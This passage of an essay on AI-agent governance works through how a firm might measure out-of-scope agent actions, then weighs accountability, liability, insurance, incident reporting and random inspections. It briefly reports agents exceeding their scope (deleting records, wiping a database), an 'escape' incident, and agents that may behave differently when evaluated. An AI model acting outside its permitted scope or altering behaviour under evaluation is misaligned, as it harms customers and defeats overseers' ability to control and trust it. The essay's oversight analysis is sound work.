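Coverage measures practice, so to measure results the firm could count out-of-scope actions per 1,000 agent-days (an agent-day is one agent running for one day). Suppose its 60 agents took 27 out-of-scope actions in the 90 days before it started tightening their limits, and 80 agents took 18 in the 90 days after it finished.

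Before: 27 ÷ (60 × 90) × 1,000 = 5 per 1,000 agent-days

After: 18 ÷ (80 × 90) × 1,000 = 2.5 per 1,000 agent-days

The number of actions fell by a third, but the rate halved because more agents were running. With counts this small, chance could account for much of the change. The standard 95% confidence interval for the reduction in the rate is about 9% to 72%, and it would be wider if one faulty agent had caused many of the actions.

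A bigger danger is that the firm gets better at noticing out-of-scope actions, so the measured rate rises even as the agents become safer. The firm should therefore write down each agent's scope, start logging, and collect a few months of data before enforcing the limits. It should also count attempts separately from completed actions. An agent that tries to delete a record and fails has caused no loss, but repeated attempts may mean that the agent is faulty or that an attacker controls it.

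Some completed actions are much worse than others, but the Australian gym assistant's removal of a customer from a waiting list and the wiping of a database would each count as one. Serious harms are too rare for most firms to measure this way. If the 60 agents caused no serious incident in 5,400 agent-days, a standard statistical rule of thumb says the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per 5,400 agent-days, or 12 serious incidents a year. One quarter without a serious incident is therefore weak evidence of safety, and firms would need to pool their data to learn much about the worst outcomes.

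The firm can better judge whether its limits reduce the rate of completed out-of-scope actions by first applying them to a randomly chosen half of its agents. Otherwise, a drop in the rate could be due to a new model or easier tasks. If coverage rises from 15% to 60% and the rate stays the same in both halves, the firm has probably enforced the wrong limits, and more enforcement won't help.

### What outsiders can do

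Most companies won't voluntarily publish a figure like 15%. Several kinds of outside pressure might push them to raise it, but there is little evidence on this for AI agents.

**A named person is accountable.** Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Zorz that Britain's senior managers regime and Australia's financial regulator APRA both expect a named person to answer for AI outcomes. He thinks the business leader who approved an agent should be accountable for its results and the security chief for its limits. Illumio sells containment software, but his proposal is consistent with the interviews with product managers who assumed someone else had checked their AI.

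Regulators have also enforced the British regime. In 2023 they fined a former chief information officer of the bank TSB £81,620 over a failed move to a new computer system, because he hadn't taken reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised its outsourcing properly. One fine doesn't show how many failures the regime has prevented. If the named person can't stop a launch, naming them only determines who gets blamed. An executive worried about being blamed may also collect signed assurances from subordinates who haven't tested anything.

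**Liability.** Nandakumara says courts and regulators have consistently held that a company remains responsible for an agent it deploys. In 2024, for example, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It ordered the airline to compensate a passenger the chatbot had misinformed about fares, though the award was only about C$800.

Liability motivates a company only as far as it expects to pay. Suppose limiting the retailer's assistant costs $20,000 and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 million loss to customers from 4% to 1%. If the retailer has to pay for the whole loss, the limits save it an average of $30,000 a year, which is more than they cost. If only a fifth of the loss leads to successful claims, the limits save it $6,000 a year, and a retailer that counts only one year's savings won't adopt them. Liability can also discourage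 honest testing, as it seems to have done with New York's bias audits.

Insurers have their own money at stake, so they have a reason to ask for narrow permissions before selling a policy, but they usually rely on questionnaires. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel a customer's cyber policy after a ransomware attack. Travelers said the customer had claimed to require a second login step for administrators but had used it only to protect its firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. The case gives companies a reason to answer truthfully, but Travelers found out only after the attack. There seems to be no research yet on whether insurance makes AI agents safer.

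**Incident reporting** has better support, though mostly from one episode, in which OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face escape led Anthropic to find its own incidents. But if a regulator punishes companies for reporting many incidents, they will mostly learn to look for them less. American aviation has partly solved this problem by letting pilots report safety problems to NASA in confidence since 1976. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days. A similar scheme for AI agents could cover near misses, which companies now have little reason to publish.

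The strongest evidence that unannounced tests reduce risk comes from workplace safety. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared Californian workplaces chosen at random for inspection with similar workplaces that weren't chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The random selection makes it much more likely that the inspections caused the improvement, though the results may not apply to software companies.

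An inspector of AI agents could pick an agent at random, use its credentials to try to delete a test record, and order it to stop. Surprise also matters because the six agencies warn that AI agents may change their behaviour when someone is evaluating them. A few tests can be enough when failures are common. If an inspector picked two of the invented firm's 60 agents at random, the chance that at least one would lack full coverage is 1 − (9/60 × 8/59), or about 98%. The inspector should always include the most powerful agents, as a careful auditor would.

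### Where stricter checks lead to box-ticking

Any of these approaches can make things worse if outsiders check the wrong thing. If regulators required an allow-list for every agent, a company with 60 agents could comply most easily by writing 60 lists that permit everything. It would then report full coverage without restricting any agent. The requirement would be harder to cheat if an inspector chose a system outside each agent's task and passed the agent only if its credentials failed to open that system.

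Stricter rules about human approval could do more damage. A law that required a person to approve every action would produce more prompts, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment became less careful as the prompts accumulated. The company would have a complete record of approvals but less real oversight than if it had requested approval for only five important actions a day.

Measures that need local judgment are also hard for outsiders to evaluate because they differ from site to site, which Athanasopoulou and colleagues see as a limit on outside monitoring. An inspector who wants identical evidence from every team may push a company towards the uniform approach that mostly failed in their study, which is the trade-off Wijen described. For filters and approval rules, asking each team what it has learned and changed would be more useful. A team that dropped an approval step last quarter,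 and can show the error rates it based that decision on, probably understands its agent better than a team that can only show a complete year of signed approvals.
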